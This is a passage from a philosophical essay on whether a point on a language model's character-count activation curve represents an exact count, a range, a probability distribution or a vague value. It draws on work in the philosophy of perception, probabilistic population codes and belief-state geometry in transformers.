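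Suppose a friend says on the phone that they have bought a red dress, and the dress is scarlet. The listener can think of it as red without thinking of it as scarlet or crimson. Anything red must be some particular shade of red, because scarlet, crimson and so on are the ways of being red, but a representation can leave the shade open. Similarly, every line with 37 to 47 characters has one of eleven exact counts, but a state can represent the range without representing any of the eleven. This is also how Halberda's walker can be sure of being in exactly one place while representing only roughly where.

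Nanay extends the distinction to magnitudes by treating a wide range as a determinable of any narrower range that it contains. Colours fit this pattern if we think of them as regions in a space of hue, saturation and brightness, where the region for red contains the region for scarlet. The series "30 to 50", "37 to 47", "42" therefore has the same structure as the series "coloured", "red", "scarlet".

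The main argument for this version is that theories of perception need general properties anyway, so they can explain the dress at dusk without adding anything new. Outside the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision, people can often see only roughly what colour something is. Attention makes perception more specific, so someone who isn't attending to the telephone on their desk may see it only as light-coloured. James Stazicker defended a similar view of attention in 2011. Nanay argues that blurred vision attributes only a rough location to an edge. Other representations leave details open too. Raleigh and Vindrola observe in *Perceptual experience and degrees of belief* that a map can show how places connect without showing how far apart they are.

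If the range is unbroken, the same situations make a state correct on both versions. The versions differ in whether the content consists of many exact situations or one general property. This difference matters little from here on, because the main question about activation vectors is when they are correct.

### Gradual, static and sudden change

An imprecise content can be analog or digital. By Beck's criterion, it is analog if recognition gets gradually harder as the magnitude grows, and digital if recognition stays equally easy (as for one to three strokes) or changes suddenly. Psychologists call the sudden pattern categorical perception, and it occurs when people look at a rainbow. The wavelength of light varies continuously across the rainbow, but people see bands, and they can distinguish a red from an orange more easily than they can distinguish two reds whose wavelengths differ by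 the same amount.

Beck argues that the line between "gradual" and "sudden" need not be arbitrary, even if the two differ only in degree, because the patterns in human perception cluster, with Weber's law in one group and categorical perception in another. This is an empirical claim about people, and it may not hold for networks. On the weekday ring, for example, Gupta and colleagues found abrupt changes at one layer and smoother ones at another.

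Beck also states the criterion in terms of sets. A content is analog if its set widens gradually as the magnitude grows, and digital if its set stays the same width or changes width suddenly. A digital content can therefore be imprecise. For example, a bathroom scale that shows whole kilograms has an imprecise content at every weight, but that content is digital by this criterion because the range is always one kilogram wide.

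### Ranges along the curve

On the range view, each point on the character-count curve stands for an interval of counts. If the point for 42 stands for 37 to 47, the point for 43 might stand for 38 to 48, and the two intervals would share ten of their eleven counts. Moving along the curve shifts the interval up or down.

Whether the content is analog in Beck's sense depends on how the width of the intervals changes with the count. If every interval extends five characters either side, the content is digital, even though the curve mirrors the count and so fits Maley's definition of an analog representation. If the intervals instead extend about 12% either side, the content is analog. The point for 10 then stands for 9 to 11, the point for 42 for 37 to 47, and the point for 100 for 88 to 112. The widening ranges of Haiku's ten features favour this second option.

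The range view has most difficulty explaining why an interval has the width it has. In *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, Morrison (2023) mentions the possibility that early stages of human perception might weight the possible values, and that the experience might then represent all values within one standard deviation of the mean. With a mean of 42 characters and a standard deviation of 5, this gives the interval from 37 to 47. If the errors are normally distributed and all counts are equally common, about 27% of the vectors with that content would be wrong. Extending the interval to two standard deviations either side of the mean, from 32 to 52, would reduce this to about 4%, but the content would be much less informative about the line.

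Choosing between one standard deviation and two seems as arbitrary as choosing between 42 and 43 was on the exact-value view. Defenders of ranges have to explain why a point stands for 37 to 47 and not 36 to 48. Blurring the ends of the range helps only a little, because a blurred range still has an approximate width. A more promising approach is to look at which counts, if any, the later layers treat alike.

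### The bell curve objection

Morrison's earlier paper raises a different problem, about how confident people become on the basis of what they see. Morrison asks what someone would believe if they trusted their experience completely, letting it alone guide their confidence. Complete trust doesn't always produce certainty. If a doctor tells a completely trusting patient that there is a 40% chance of a fracture, the patient ends up 40% confident of a fracture.

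Suppose someone looks straight ahead while an oval appears at the edge of their vision, and they completely trust what they see. They will probably be most confident in one particular elongation, a little less confident in slightly rounder or narrower ovals, and much less confident in very different ones, so a graph of their confidence would be bell-shaped. But if the experience represented only a range of elongations, complete trust should produce a plateau, with equal confidence in every elongation within the range and none outside it.

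Morrison gives a similar example with number. Readers fix their eyes on a cross and estimate the number of vertical bars off to one side. Most are confident that there are more than three and fewer than ten, and if they have to choose, they say five or six. When the cross is nearer the bars, they are confident that there are more than four and fewer than eight. They still usually say five or six, but it feels less like a guess. The range view predicts this narrowing, but the preference for five or six is harder to explain, because no value in a plain range is favored over the others.

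An "either/or" content has the same problem. If a viewer's experience represents only that a distant figure is either Isaac or Aaron, it can't explain why the viewer is slightly more confident that the figure is Isaac. Morrison concludes that experiences themselves assign degrees of confidence.

The objection can be adapted to a network, which has no beliefs but does assign a probability to a line break. Suppose lines wrap at 50 characters and the point for 42 stands for the range from 37 to 47. If the later layers relied only on this range and treated its eleven counts alike, the word "aluminum", which needs ten characters, would get a 64% chance of a line break, because it fails to fit at seven of the eleven counts. A bell curve centred on 42 with a standard deviation of 5 gives almost the same answer, 62%. The answers differ more for a word that needs only three characters. It fits at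 every count in the range, so the range gives no chance of a break, while the bell curve gives 14%. The objection is therefore as much about values outside the range as about the peak in the middle.

### Three replies

Nanay replies that representing a general property doesn't require treating all its specific forms as equally likely. Someone who hears that an armchair is red and pictures it will tend to picture some shades and not others, because they have seen more armchairs in those shades. Likewise, the viewer at dusk will find some reds more likely than others, depending on which reddish dresses they have seen before.

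This explains why confidence might be uneven, but not why it peaks where it does. A viewer's past experience of ovals stays the same from one trial to the next, while the peak moves with the oval in front of them. The same problem arises with the character count. Low counts are more common than high ones in the texts that Gurnee's team prepared. If each line width supplied the same amount of text, a count of 37 would come up about a fifth more often than a count of 47. Past exposure would therefore make confidence slope gently down from 37 to 47, with no peak at 42.

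Nanay also concedes a good deal in this reply. If representing the dress as red includes representing some shades as more likely than others, the content already contains a weighting of possibilities, which Nanay introduced general properties to avoid.

Raleigh and Vindrola reply instead that a graded belief can come from evidence that isn't graded. Someone who knows only that a coin landed either heads or tails can reasonably be 50% confident in each, although the evidence contains no probabilities. They needn't first reason from a principle about how to divide their confidence. Similarly, someone who learns that a stick is about a metre long might directly form confidences that follow a bell curve, peaking at exactly one metre. Someone who learns that a shirt is red might be most confident in typical reds. They argue that Morrison's plateau depends on treating the content as a range with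 precise limits, which "about a metre" doesn't have.

Raleigh and Vindrola accept that these responses sometimes depend on background knowledge of how people use words like "red", but see no reason why they always must. They add an example that doesn't involve words, an out-of-focus photograph of a table. A viewer will naturally be most confident that the table's edge lies near the middle of the blur, and less confident toward either side, although a photograph doesn't assign confidence to anything.

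The problem with the stick example is that "about a metre" singles out a central value, so a perceptual content that resembles it is more than a plain range. Evidence that the stick is between 90 and 110 centimetres long would not favour the middle of that range. Imprecise limits alone would make the edges of the range gradual without favouring its centre. Raleigh and Vindrola themselves say something close to this about a speckled hen. If the hen looks to have somewhere between about 25 and about 60 speckles, they think it looks no more like a hen with 44 than like one with 40, since both numbers fall well within the range.

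The photograph example has a similar weakness. The picture's tone changes gradually across the blur, which marks out the middle. So the example shows that graded confidence needn't come from a representation of confidence, but not that it can come from a range whose members are all alike.

A better defence of the range view appeals to noise. Suppose the state for "37 to 47" occurs most often when the line has 42 characters, and less often as the true count moves away from 42. If this decline follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5, a line of 37 characters is about 61% as likely as a line of 42 to produce the state, and a line of 36 about 49% as likely. A system that had adapted to these frequencies would be most confident in 42, and its confidence would fall gradually on either side, including outside the range. This confidence would follow a bell curve even though the content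 of the state was just a range.

Morrison's 2023 paper describes a view of this kind. On this view, a passenger with closed eyes feels a car turn by somewhere between 80 and 100 degrees. If they are more confident in some angles than others, this is because they believe those angles were more likely to produce the feeling, or because they have prior beliefs about the angles of most junctions.

The 2016 paper gives reasons to doubt that beliefs play this part in human perception. People don't usually feel that they are discounting their experience, as they do when something looks red but they know it is white. They also still feel drawn towards a certain level of confidence when they know better. For example, a stranger can look as though he is probably Isaac even to someone who knows that Isaac is out of town. If the adjustment comes from a fast, automatic mechanism that is unaffected by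 other beliefs, Morrison sees little reason to call it a belief and would count it as part of perception.

The first of these objections depends on introspection, and we have no comparable evidence about how a network arrives at the probability of a line break. The adjustment also doesn't have to be a belief. Training adjusts the later layers to improve predictions, so their weights could come to reflect how often each count produces each state. The network could then give a 14% chance of a break before a three-character word even if the point stood only for "37 to 47".

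This answers the bell curve objection, but it gives no reason to prefer ranges to exact values. The calculation uses only how often each count produces the state, not the width of the range. If the same state stood for exactly 42, the later layers could learn the same frequencies and make the same predictions.

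## The view that a point stands for a probability distribution

Those who think a point stands for an exact value or a range can say that later layers learn how much weight to give each possible count, based on how often that count produces each state. On the probability view, those weights are already part of how a vector near 42 represents the line.

### Perceptual confidence

Morrison defends a view of this kind, called perceptual confidence, about human experience. In Morrison's example, someone watches a figure approach from far away. At first it looks as though it could be Isaac, then as though it's probably Isaac, and finally it just looks like Isaac. Morrison holds that the experience itself assigns increasing confidence to the possibility that the figure is Isaac, whereas on the usual account there is confidence only once the watcher forms a belief.

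The main argument for this view is the bell curve objection to ranges. It should appeal most to philosophers who think an experience represents whatever it normally leads people to believe. On such a theory, if an experience normally makes someone 55% confident that they see Isaac, it assigns 55% confidence to Isaac.

Perceptual confidence doesn't require full probability theory. The confidences need not add up to 100%, and an experience might assign only a minimum, such as "at least 60%". But an ungraded "maybe" isn't enough, because in the 2023 paper Morrison requires some ratio that approximately describes how much more confidence one possibility gets than another. For a state near 42 with a spread of 5, the ratio of confidence in 42 to confidence in 50 would be about 3.6 to 1.

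The same paper finds the scientific evidence supportive but not decisive, partly because the brain might discard any early weighting before conscious experience and keep only the winning value. A similar problem that doesn't involve consciousness arises in networks, where one layer might represent a distribution while a later layer represents only its peak.

### Content or attitude

Philosophers distinguish the content of a mental state from the attitude someone takes towards it. Believing that it will rain and hoping that it will rain have the same content but are different attitudes. Probability could belong to the content or the attitude. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain has a belief about a probability. A child who is fairly sure it will rain has a graded attitude towards "it will rain", which doesn't require the concept of probability.

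Suppose a ball has rolled to a stop, and an experience has the content "there is a 50% chance that the ball is 8 metres away". The chance is now either 100% or zero, so the content is false. Morrison suggests "this experience assigns 50% confidence to 8 metres" or "I should be 50% confident in 8 metres" instead. These are sophisticated contents for an experience, and even more so for an activation vector. A simpler candidate for a vector's content would be a frequency, such as "8% of the texts that put the network in this state have a line of 42 characters".

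Gross, in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, weighs the two options without choosing. The attitude version requires less sophistication, and it doesn't require objective probabilities for the state to represent accurately. But the sophistication might have evolved, and Bayesian models of vision already assume objective frequencies, such as how often each orientation occurs in natural scenes. It also matters whether the same vehicle can be reused with a different attitude. A network might do this by changing a vector's length but not its direction, if length measures confidence.

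The choice affects how inexact the contents are. On the attitude version, every content can be as sharp as on the exact-value view, because the state includes one graded attitude to "42", another to "43", and so on. Halberda's position is similar, except that each state has one value with one degree of confidence, instead of many values with a degree of confidence for each.

### Population codes

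Neuroscientists have worked out in detail how one physical state could represent a probability distribution. Zemel, Dayan and Pouget proposed in 1998 that the joint activity of many neurons encodes a distribution over a stimulus, and in 2006 Ma and colleagues developed a version called a probabilistic population code.

In a hypothetical population of neurons, neuron i responds most to its preferred count, sᵢ. Its expected number of spikes in response to a count s, fᵢ(s), is a Gaussian curve of width t centered on sᵢ. The preferred counts are evenly spaced, and the actual numbers of spikes, rᵢ, vary independently with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events that occur at a steady average rate.

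1. The probability that neuron i fires rᵢ spikes when the true count is s is proportional to fᵢ(s)^rᵢ × e^(−fᵢ(s)).
2. Because the neurons are independent, the probability of the whole pattern is the product of these terms. Even spacing makes the total expected activity about the same for every s, so the exponential factors don't help to tell counts apart.
3. Taking logarithms leaves a constant minus Σ rᵢ(s − sᵢ)² / 2t².
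4. If R is the total number of spikes and m is the average preferred count of the neurons that fired, weighted by their spikes, this equals another constant minus R(s − m)² / 2t².

That is the logarithm of a bell curve. If all counts are equally likely beforehand, the posterior distribution (the probabilities given the spikes) has mean m and variance t²/R, so one pattern of spikes gives both a best value and a spread. With t = 10, suppose the neurons for 32, 40, 44 and 52 fire one spike each. The mean is 42, the variance is 100/4 = 25, and the spread is 5. Sixteen spikes with the same mean would give a spread of 2.5.

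The width of the distribution doesn't depend on how widely the activity is spread across neurons. Four spikes from the neuron for 42 would give the same posterior as the four scattered spikes above, because the posterior depends only on the average of the spikes' preferred values and the total number of spikes.

The code also makes it easy to combine evidence. Suppose one group of neurons fires 4 spikes centred on 42, and another group with the same tuning fires 12 centred on 46. A later group that adds the spikes will have 16 centred on 45, with a spread of 2.5. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for two independent pieces of evidence, so the later group can combine them without multiplying probabilities.

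The ten count features in Haiku look like such a population because their responses are hill-shaped and overlap. But the formula assumes that spikes are random, whereas the text determines Haiku's activations. Total activity in the ten features would therefore indicate reliability only if training had created that relationship.

### Belief states in transformers

The clearest network evidence comes from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. For example, a machine might have two states, A and B. In A it emits F 80% of the time and Q 20% of the time, and in B the reverse. After each token, it has a 10% chance of switching state. An observer who starts out undecided and sees F should be 80% sure that the machine was in A when it emitted the token, and so 74% sure that it is in A now (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 ×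 0.1). A second F raises this to 84%, and a Q after that lowers it to 55%. This running distribution over hidden states is called a belief state, and it contains everything in the past tokens that helps predict the next ones.

If a machine has three hidden states, every possible belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the centre for an even split. For one such machine, Mess3, the belief states an observer can reach form a fractal. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3's tokens and found a linear projection of its final activations that closely resembled the fractal.

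In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same geometry in six open language models not trained for the task. They prompted each model with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. For each sequence, they fitted a linear probe to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief states.

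A model that predicts well has to compute next-token probabilities, so the probe might be detecting those probabilities rather than belief states. Mess3 can't be used to separate the two, because its next-token probabilities determine the belief state. In two other families of machines, which emit only two different letters, belief states contain more information than the next-token probabilities, and the activations predicted the belief states better than those probabilities could.

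Balcells and colleagues also replaced or shifted the belief component at the last ten positions to match a different history. In the last third of the layers, this moved the models' predictions to what the new belief implied, while injecting unrelated random beliefs did not. The effect might still come from changing the part of the belief that determines the next token. Probes also scored surprisingly well on most control sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before, so a high probe score alone is weaker evidence than it looks.

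How much does this tell us about the curve for character counts? If a network represented distributions over counts in the same linear way, an even split between 42 and 60 would lie halfway along the straight line joining their two points, off the curve. Moving along the curve would be different, since it would pass through states that are confident of the counts in between. (When researchers steer activations along a manifold in this way, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports, the network's output distribution changes smoothly from one end to the other.)

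The weekday ring allows a rough check of this view. On an even ring of seven days, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, so an even mixture of Monday and Tuesday should lie halfway between them along the ring and 10% closer to the centre. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the vectors moved inward more than twice that far and hardly moved along the ring. So the ring doesn't seem to represent doubt between two days as a mixture of the two, at least in those sentences.

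Uncertainty about the character count would also have a different source from uncertainty about a hidden state. Even an ideal observer would be unsure of the machine's hidden state, because the letters don't fully determine it. The text of a line does determine its length, so an ideal observer who knew the length of every token would give 42 a probability of 100%. The theory of belief states therefore predicts no spread over counts. If Haiku does represent a spread, it must come from the limits of Haiku's counting.

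### Networks with a built-in mean and variance

A variational autoencoder uses probability distributions to compress each input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers. For each number, the first half of the network (the encoder) outputs a mean and a variance. The system then draws a random value from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the second half (the decoder) reconstructs the input from the drawn values.

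In a variational autoencoder, we know what the variance does without decoding it, because the sampling step uses it as a variance. But the decoder receives only the sampled value, not the variance. The distribution is also over positions in the network's own code, which need not correspond to any quantity in the world. So even a labelled mean and variance do not settle what the state represents about the input, or to which part of the network.

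### Why decodability is too cheap

A vector doesn't represent a distribution just because researchers can compute one from it, since they can do the same with the reading of any measuring instrument. Suppose a thermometer reads 23 degrees and has a typical error of half a degree. Someone who knows about the error can compute a bell curve centred on 23 with a spread of 0.5. Someone who also knows that the room is usually 20 degrees, give or take 1, will compute a different curve, centred on 22.4 with a spread of 0.45. Both calculations are sound. If they were enough for representation, the thermometer would represent both distributions, and a different one for every observer with different background knowledge.

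Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, call this result pan-probabilism. Their example is a neuron whose firing rate is proportional to the speed of a car. They also reject the opposite extreme, the view that a brain represents a distribution only if it also represents the mathematics of probability. On that view, almost no one except people doing statistics would represent distributions.

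Requiring the width to vary with the state helps, but it isn't enough, because a state can vary with uncertainty without representing it. The requirement does exclude the thermometer, whose half-degree error is the same at every reading and comes from the observer's knowledge, while allowing a population code, in which the number of spikes sets the width each time. But a driver at night might represent the darkness, and learn to trust their speed estimates less when it is dark. An experimenter could then decode a distribution over speeds from the driver's estimates of speed and darkness together. Similarly, a direction in Haiku's activations might track unusually long words, which happen to make the count less reliable.

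Belief states are a stronger case than the thermometer because researchers calculate the target distribution from the letters, independently of the activations, and then find it in the activations in a simple linear form. However, a belief state is a function of the letters so far, so the activations might instead represent some exact fact about those letters from which the probabilities happen to follow.

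### What use adds

Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, argues that a state carries information about many things, and that how it is used determines which of them is its content. His example is a 2008 model of motion perception by the neuroscientist Jeffrey Beck and colleagues. Monkeys watch a field of moving dots, some of which drift in the same direction, and earn a reward for moving their eyes that way. Neurons in one area respond to the motion at each moment. Neurons in a second area add up this activity over time, and a third stage picks the most likely direction.

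Activity in the second area carries information about a distribution over directions, but also about the single best direction, the pattern of light on the retina and the coming eye movement. According to Shea, only the information that helps explain how the monkey earns nearly as much reward as possible counts as content. The second area adds up spikes, which gives more weight to moments when the evidence was better, as in the worked example above. This weighting explains the monkey's success, and reward-based learning has kept the mechanism because it succeeds.

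This gives the right answer for a thermometer in a heating system. The system switches the boiler on when the reading drops below 20 degrees, and its success doesn't depend on any width. For Shea, though, the function of the whole mechanism fixes the content, not the next stage alone. In the monkey case, cells in the second area also respond to the size of the reward on offer, so they may represent probability multiplied by reward rather than probability alone.

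Use narrows the options, but Lippl and colleagues doubt that it narrows them enough. Suppose someone estimates a car's speed by averaging their measurement with the usual speed on that road. They give the usual speed a weight of a/(1 + a) and the measurement a weight of 1/(1 + a), where a is larger when they feel less sure. This looks like a rule of thumb, but it's also exactly the Bayesian estimate if speeds on the road have a variance of 1 and measurement errors have a variance of a. Almost any sensible rule is Bayesian under some set of assumptions, so a researcher who is free to choose the assumptions can call almost any system probabilistic.

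Their solution is to require two kinds of generality. The state has to encode uncertainty whatever its source, whether darkness, rain or distraction. It also has to make new tasks easier to learn, by letting the system apply the same uncertainty to a new decision without relearning how darkness should affect that decision. These conditions seem demanding but fair. For the character count, they replace a question about interpretation with the question of whether later layers respond to the width in the same way across texts and tasks.

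### Competition and mere sensitivity

Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, starts from the observation that neurons that respond most to gratings tilted by 30 degrees also fire substantially in response to a vertical one. If their firing represented a probability that the grating was tilted by 30 degrees, one might expect the vertical grating to look slightly tilted, but it doesn't.

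A population code removes much of the puzzle, because one neuron's firing doesn't stand for one probability. Suppose the tuning width is 20 degrees. A neuron that prefers a tilt of 30 degrees then fires at about a third of its maximum for a vertical grating. But if the population fires 100 spikes in all, the posterior spread is only 2 degrees, so a tilt of 30 degrees is fifteen times that far from the peak and has almost no probability. Block replies that nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that combines the population's activity in this way. Gross points out that any account on which many neurons jointly represent something needs such a mechanism, including Block's own.

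On the competition account, different orientations compete for dominance, and only the winner, or a merger of several, reaches experience. Block uses this account to reinterpret a 2015 experiment by van Bergen and colleagues, in which people in a brain scanner turned a bar to match the tilt of a grating. On trials where the distribution decoded from visual cortex was wider, people's answers varied more, even when the grating had the same tilt. Block says that "degree of competition" describes these results as well as "uncertainty" does.

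Gross replies that if competition involves the same quantities and calculations as the probabilistic model, it differs only in name, and if it's a real alternative, it has to predict the data. The decoded spread predicted how much people's answers varied, but the width of the neural response, the obvious measure of competition, did not. This seems a good reply to competition as Block describes it, though a more detailed account of competition might do better.

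Block's other objection, that a system can respond appropriately to uncertainty without representing it, is harder to answer. Researchers split the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a fluctuating supply. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful on average, and more in the fluctuating pot when nutrients were scarce. They responded to variability, but they have no nervous system, and nobody has found anything in them that represents variability.

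Gross has two replies, depending on whether probability belongs in the content or the attitude. If it's in the content, Shea's conditions distinguish the states in visual cortex from mere sensitivity. If it's in the attitude, the objection loses its force, because once a state represents something, its functional role alone settles which attitude the system has. The second reply is also available for networks, but only for states that we already have reason to count as representations.

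### Questions, smudges and axioms

Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, objects that confidence is always about the answer to a particular question. Someone looking at a tablecloth by candlelight may be very confident that it's red and not blue, but unsure whether it's scarlet or crimson. Their experience is the same whichever question they consider, so it can't have a single degree of confidence. Denison thinks that experience instead has precision, which is how well it separates nearby values along a dimension such as colour or distance. On this view, confidence comes later, when someone making a decision sets boundaries between the possible answers.

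This counts against attaching confidence to ready-made categories, but much less against a distribution over a whole dimension, because one distribution can be used to answer many questions. For instance, the bell curve around 42 gives a probability of a line break for a next word of any length. Whole-number counts also have natural boundaries, which distances lack.

Another of Denison's examples applies more directly to networks. A short-sighted person without glasses sees a crisp black dot as a blur, and has the same experience when looking at a real smudge with glasses on. We could read the blur as a probability distribution over the dot's location, but the smudge really is spread out. So we can't tell from the shape of a graded state whether its grades are probabilities. A short activation vector, for example, could represent an uncertain count or a weakly present one.

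Colombo and Fresco (2025), in *Why Perceptual Experiences cannot be Probabilistic*, argue that talk of perceptual confidence is undefined because experiences don't satisfy the formal conditions for probabilities. No probability can be negative, the whole set of possibilities must get 1, and the probability of "A or B" must be the sum of the two when A and B exclude each other. The set must also contain the negation of each possibility and the combinations of several. Morrison had already allowed that confidences may fall short of these axioms, and treats them as an ideal. The dispute is then over how far a state can fall short of the axioms and still assign probabilities.

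A network can easily meet part of this requirement. The final layer of a language model produces positive numbers that add up to 1 across all possible next tokens. Negations and combinations are also simple to define over a set of 150 possible counts. But only the researchers' softmax normalises anything over counts, since the network doesn't do so in its middle layers.

### How much of a distribution?

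Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of "probabilistic". In *Is perception probabilistic?*, Rahnev, Block and colleagues bring together two defenders of probabilistic perception, Jehee and Denison, and two sceptics, Rahnev and Block. (Denison can consistently be a defender here, because the defenders' claim is about processing in the brain and not about conscious experience.) The sceptics separate two claims:

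| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the distribution | The experimenter | The brain |
| What it takes | Behaviour depends on more than one summary of the distribution, such as both mean and variance | The brain's distribution satisfies the axioms of probability |
| What it covers | One quantity in one task | Everything the organism can perceive |

The sceptics illustrate the weak version with an imaginary single-celled organism that has two sensors. One detects a chemical from food, and the other detects a chemical that is more concentrated when the first sensor is more reliable. The organism moves forward when the sum of the two signals exceeds a threshold. An experimenter could say it approaches food only when it's sure, and its behaviour does depend on both a mean and a variance, but it has no model of where food might be. The sceptics conclude that all the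 existing evidence supports only the weak version.

The strong version claims more than is needed to explain the character count. One of the sceptics' main worries is that nobody can list everything a person might perceive, since people keep learning new categories. This worry doesn't apply to counts, because the possible values are just the whole numbers up to some limit. It makes more sense here to make an intermediate claim that the network's own states determine a probability distribution over the character count, and that later layers use it as a distribution.

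The sceptics favour a simpler view, that a perceptual state may contain only a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty. The population code above fits both views, because its posterior is always a bell curve, and a mean and a width completely determine a bell curve. Jehee and Denison accept that showing that perceptual states contain more than this takes evidence of distributions with other shapes. Belief states do contain more. With three hidden states, a belief state specifies how the remaining 30% divides between B and C, which "probably A, 70% sure" leaves open.

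A line that contains a tab would be a similar case for character counts, because some programs count the tab as one character and others as eight. The line then has either 42 or 49 characters. A best guess with a width would put some weight on 45, but a full distribution could have separate peaks at 42 and 49.

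## The view that a point's content has no sharp boundary

On the vagueness view, a vector near 42 represents a count of about 42, with no sharp cutoff between the counts that make it correct and those that don't. Exact values, ranges and distributions, by contrast, are all sharply defined. Even a range stops at a particular count.

The vagueness view differs from the range view even if the two agree about most lines. If the content is "37 to 47", the vector is correct for a line of 47 characters and incorrect for a line of 48, so there is a fact about where the correct counts stop, even for someone who doesn't know it. On most versions of the vagueness view, there is no such fact.

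Andrew Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, observes that philosophers typically treat vagueness as a property of terms or concepts and imprecision as a property of experiences, and that a term for an imprecise experience can itself be sharp. (Du uses "vague" for blurred and peripheral vision, but notes that other philosophers call the same cases imprecise, uncertain or indeterminate.) An activation vector isn't a word, so it isn't obvious that it can be vague, and a defender of the view has to explain where its vagueness comes from. The best explanation is probably that the vector's content depends on facts that change gradually, such as how reliably the vector occurs with each count, so there is no step at which the content could stop.

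### Thresholds by convention

One way to decide which counts "about 42" covers is to include every count that the system can't tell apart from 42. Psychologists call the smallest difference that people can detect a just noticeable difference. As Beck explains, its size depends on an arbitrary criterion that researchers choose, such as 75% correct, so it isn't a fixed limit. A lower criterion gives a smaller difference.

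The character count has the same problem. Suppose estimates of any count are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 5, and we judge which of two lines is longer by comparing their estimates. If the lines differ by d characters, the judgement is right with probability Φ(d / (5√2)). The table shows which counts are too close to 42 to meet each criterion.

| Criterion | Difference needed | Counts too close to 42 | Is 47 among them? |
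|---|---|---|---|
| 60% correct | 1.8 | 41 to 43 | No |
| 75% correct | 4.8 | 38 to 46 | No |
| 80% correct | 6.0 | 37 to 47 | Yes |
| 90% correct | 9.1 | 33 to 51 | Yes |

Raising the criterion from 75% to 80% brings 47 into the interval, although the network has not changed. We cannot avoid choosing a criterion by accepting any accuracy above chance, because accuracy is above chance for every difference and the interval would shrink to 42 alone.

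Defining discrimination by knowledge still leaves the difficulty of where to set the threshold. Morrison's *Triangulating How Things Look* contrasts most vision scientists, who define discrimination by how often people answer correctly, with the philosopher Timothy Williamson, for whom two colours are discriminable only if someone can know that they differ. But such knowledge presumably requires some degree of reliability, and it is hard to see why 80% would be enough and 79% would not.

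The width also depends on the task. Block points out in *Just noticeable differences* that people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but discriminate many thousands. Content based on what they can identify would be much coarser than content based on what they can discriminate, and both are real abilities. Discrimination data therefore don't set a boundary, though something else might, such as a sudden change in what the later layers do.

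### A sorites along the curve

If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a heap of ten thousand grains should still be a heap when all but one have been removed, one at a time. Philosophers call an argument of this form a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, describe a version with thirty coloured patches that run from red to yellow, in which each patch looks the same as the next. If any patch that looks the same as a red-looking patch must also look red, then the yellow patch looks red.

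We can build a similar series on the character-count curve by starting at the point for 42 and moving in steps of a tenth of a character. After 400 steps we reach the point for 82.

1. The point for 42 correctly represents a line of 42 characters.
2. If any point in the series correctly represents a line of 42 characters, so does the next point.
3. Therefore, the point for 82 correctly represents a line of 42 characters.

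The conclusion is false on any view. The second premise is tempting because, with a scatter of 5 characters, comparing two neighbouring points would give their correct order only 50.6% of the time. It seems odd for a difference this small to separate a correct representation from an incorrect one.

On both the exact-value view and the range view, the second premise is false. If each point stands for the nearest whole number, the premise fails at about the fifth step, where the nearest count changes from 42 to 43. If each point stands for a range that extends five characters on either side, the premise fails at about the fiftieth step. Both answers to the sorites therefore depend on assuming a boundary from the start.

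Many tiny steps can add up because being hard to tell apart is not transitive. With a criterion of 75%, we can't tell 42 from 46 or 46 from 50, but we can easily tell 42 from 50. Hellie (2005), in *Noise and Perceptual Indiscriminability*, holds that perception represents colours inexactly because of noise that shows up in experience itself, and that this inexactness produces apparent failures of transitivity. Whether the failures are genuine depends on what one means by the transitivity of indiscriminability.

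Lee separates the meanings by modelling each experience as a region in a space of qualities rather than a point. Two colours are strongly discriminable if their regions don't overlap, and weakly discriminable if their regions overlap only in part. Failing to be strongly discriminable is not transitive. For example, the range 37 to 47 overlaps 42 to 52, which overlaps 48 to 58, but the first and last ranges don't overlap. Failing to be even weakly discriminable is transitive, because it requires the regions to be identical.

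Pelling (2008), in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability*, replies that Hellie hasn't shown that colour perception represents inexactly. Pelling argues that some experiences would display non-transitivity whether their contents were exact or inexact. This seems right for the character count too. The example with 42, 46 and 50 relied only on the scatter of the estimates, so it works just as well if each vector stands for one exact count.

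### Can a third point find the boundary?

Some philosophers deny that a perceptual sorites can be constructed. Delia Graff, as Chuard and Corry report, argues that somewhere in the series two neighbouring patches must look different. For activation vectors, this is trivially true in one sense, because all 401 vectors are different and a network with fixed weights can respond to each a little differently. But a tiny difference at every step gives no reason to put the boundary at one step in particular. A large jump would help, and Gupta and colleagues found abrupt changes of this kind between weekdays at an early layer. The sorites may therefore have a straightforward answer for weekdays even if it has none for character counts.

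Another suggestion is that two paint chips that seem to look the same may have looked different all along if a third chip can be discriminated from only one of them. Morrison calls this the triangulation view and argues that it fails because of noise. Deciding whether a coin is biased towards tails takes more flips the closer the bias is to even. In the same way, finding out which side of the limit of discrimination a chip is on takes more looks the closer the chip is to that limit.

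For the character count, we could try to separate the points for 42 and 42.1 by comparing each with the point for 46.8. The success rates would be 75.1% and 74.7%, just above and just below the 75% threshold, and it would take tens of thousands of trials to tell them apart. Comparing 42 and 42.1 directly would take fewer. The later layers can't take repeated samples at all, because they have only one vector for the current line.

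### Three treatments of "this point represents 47"

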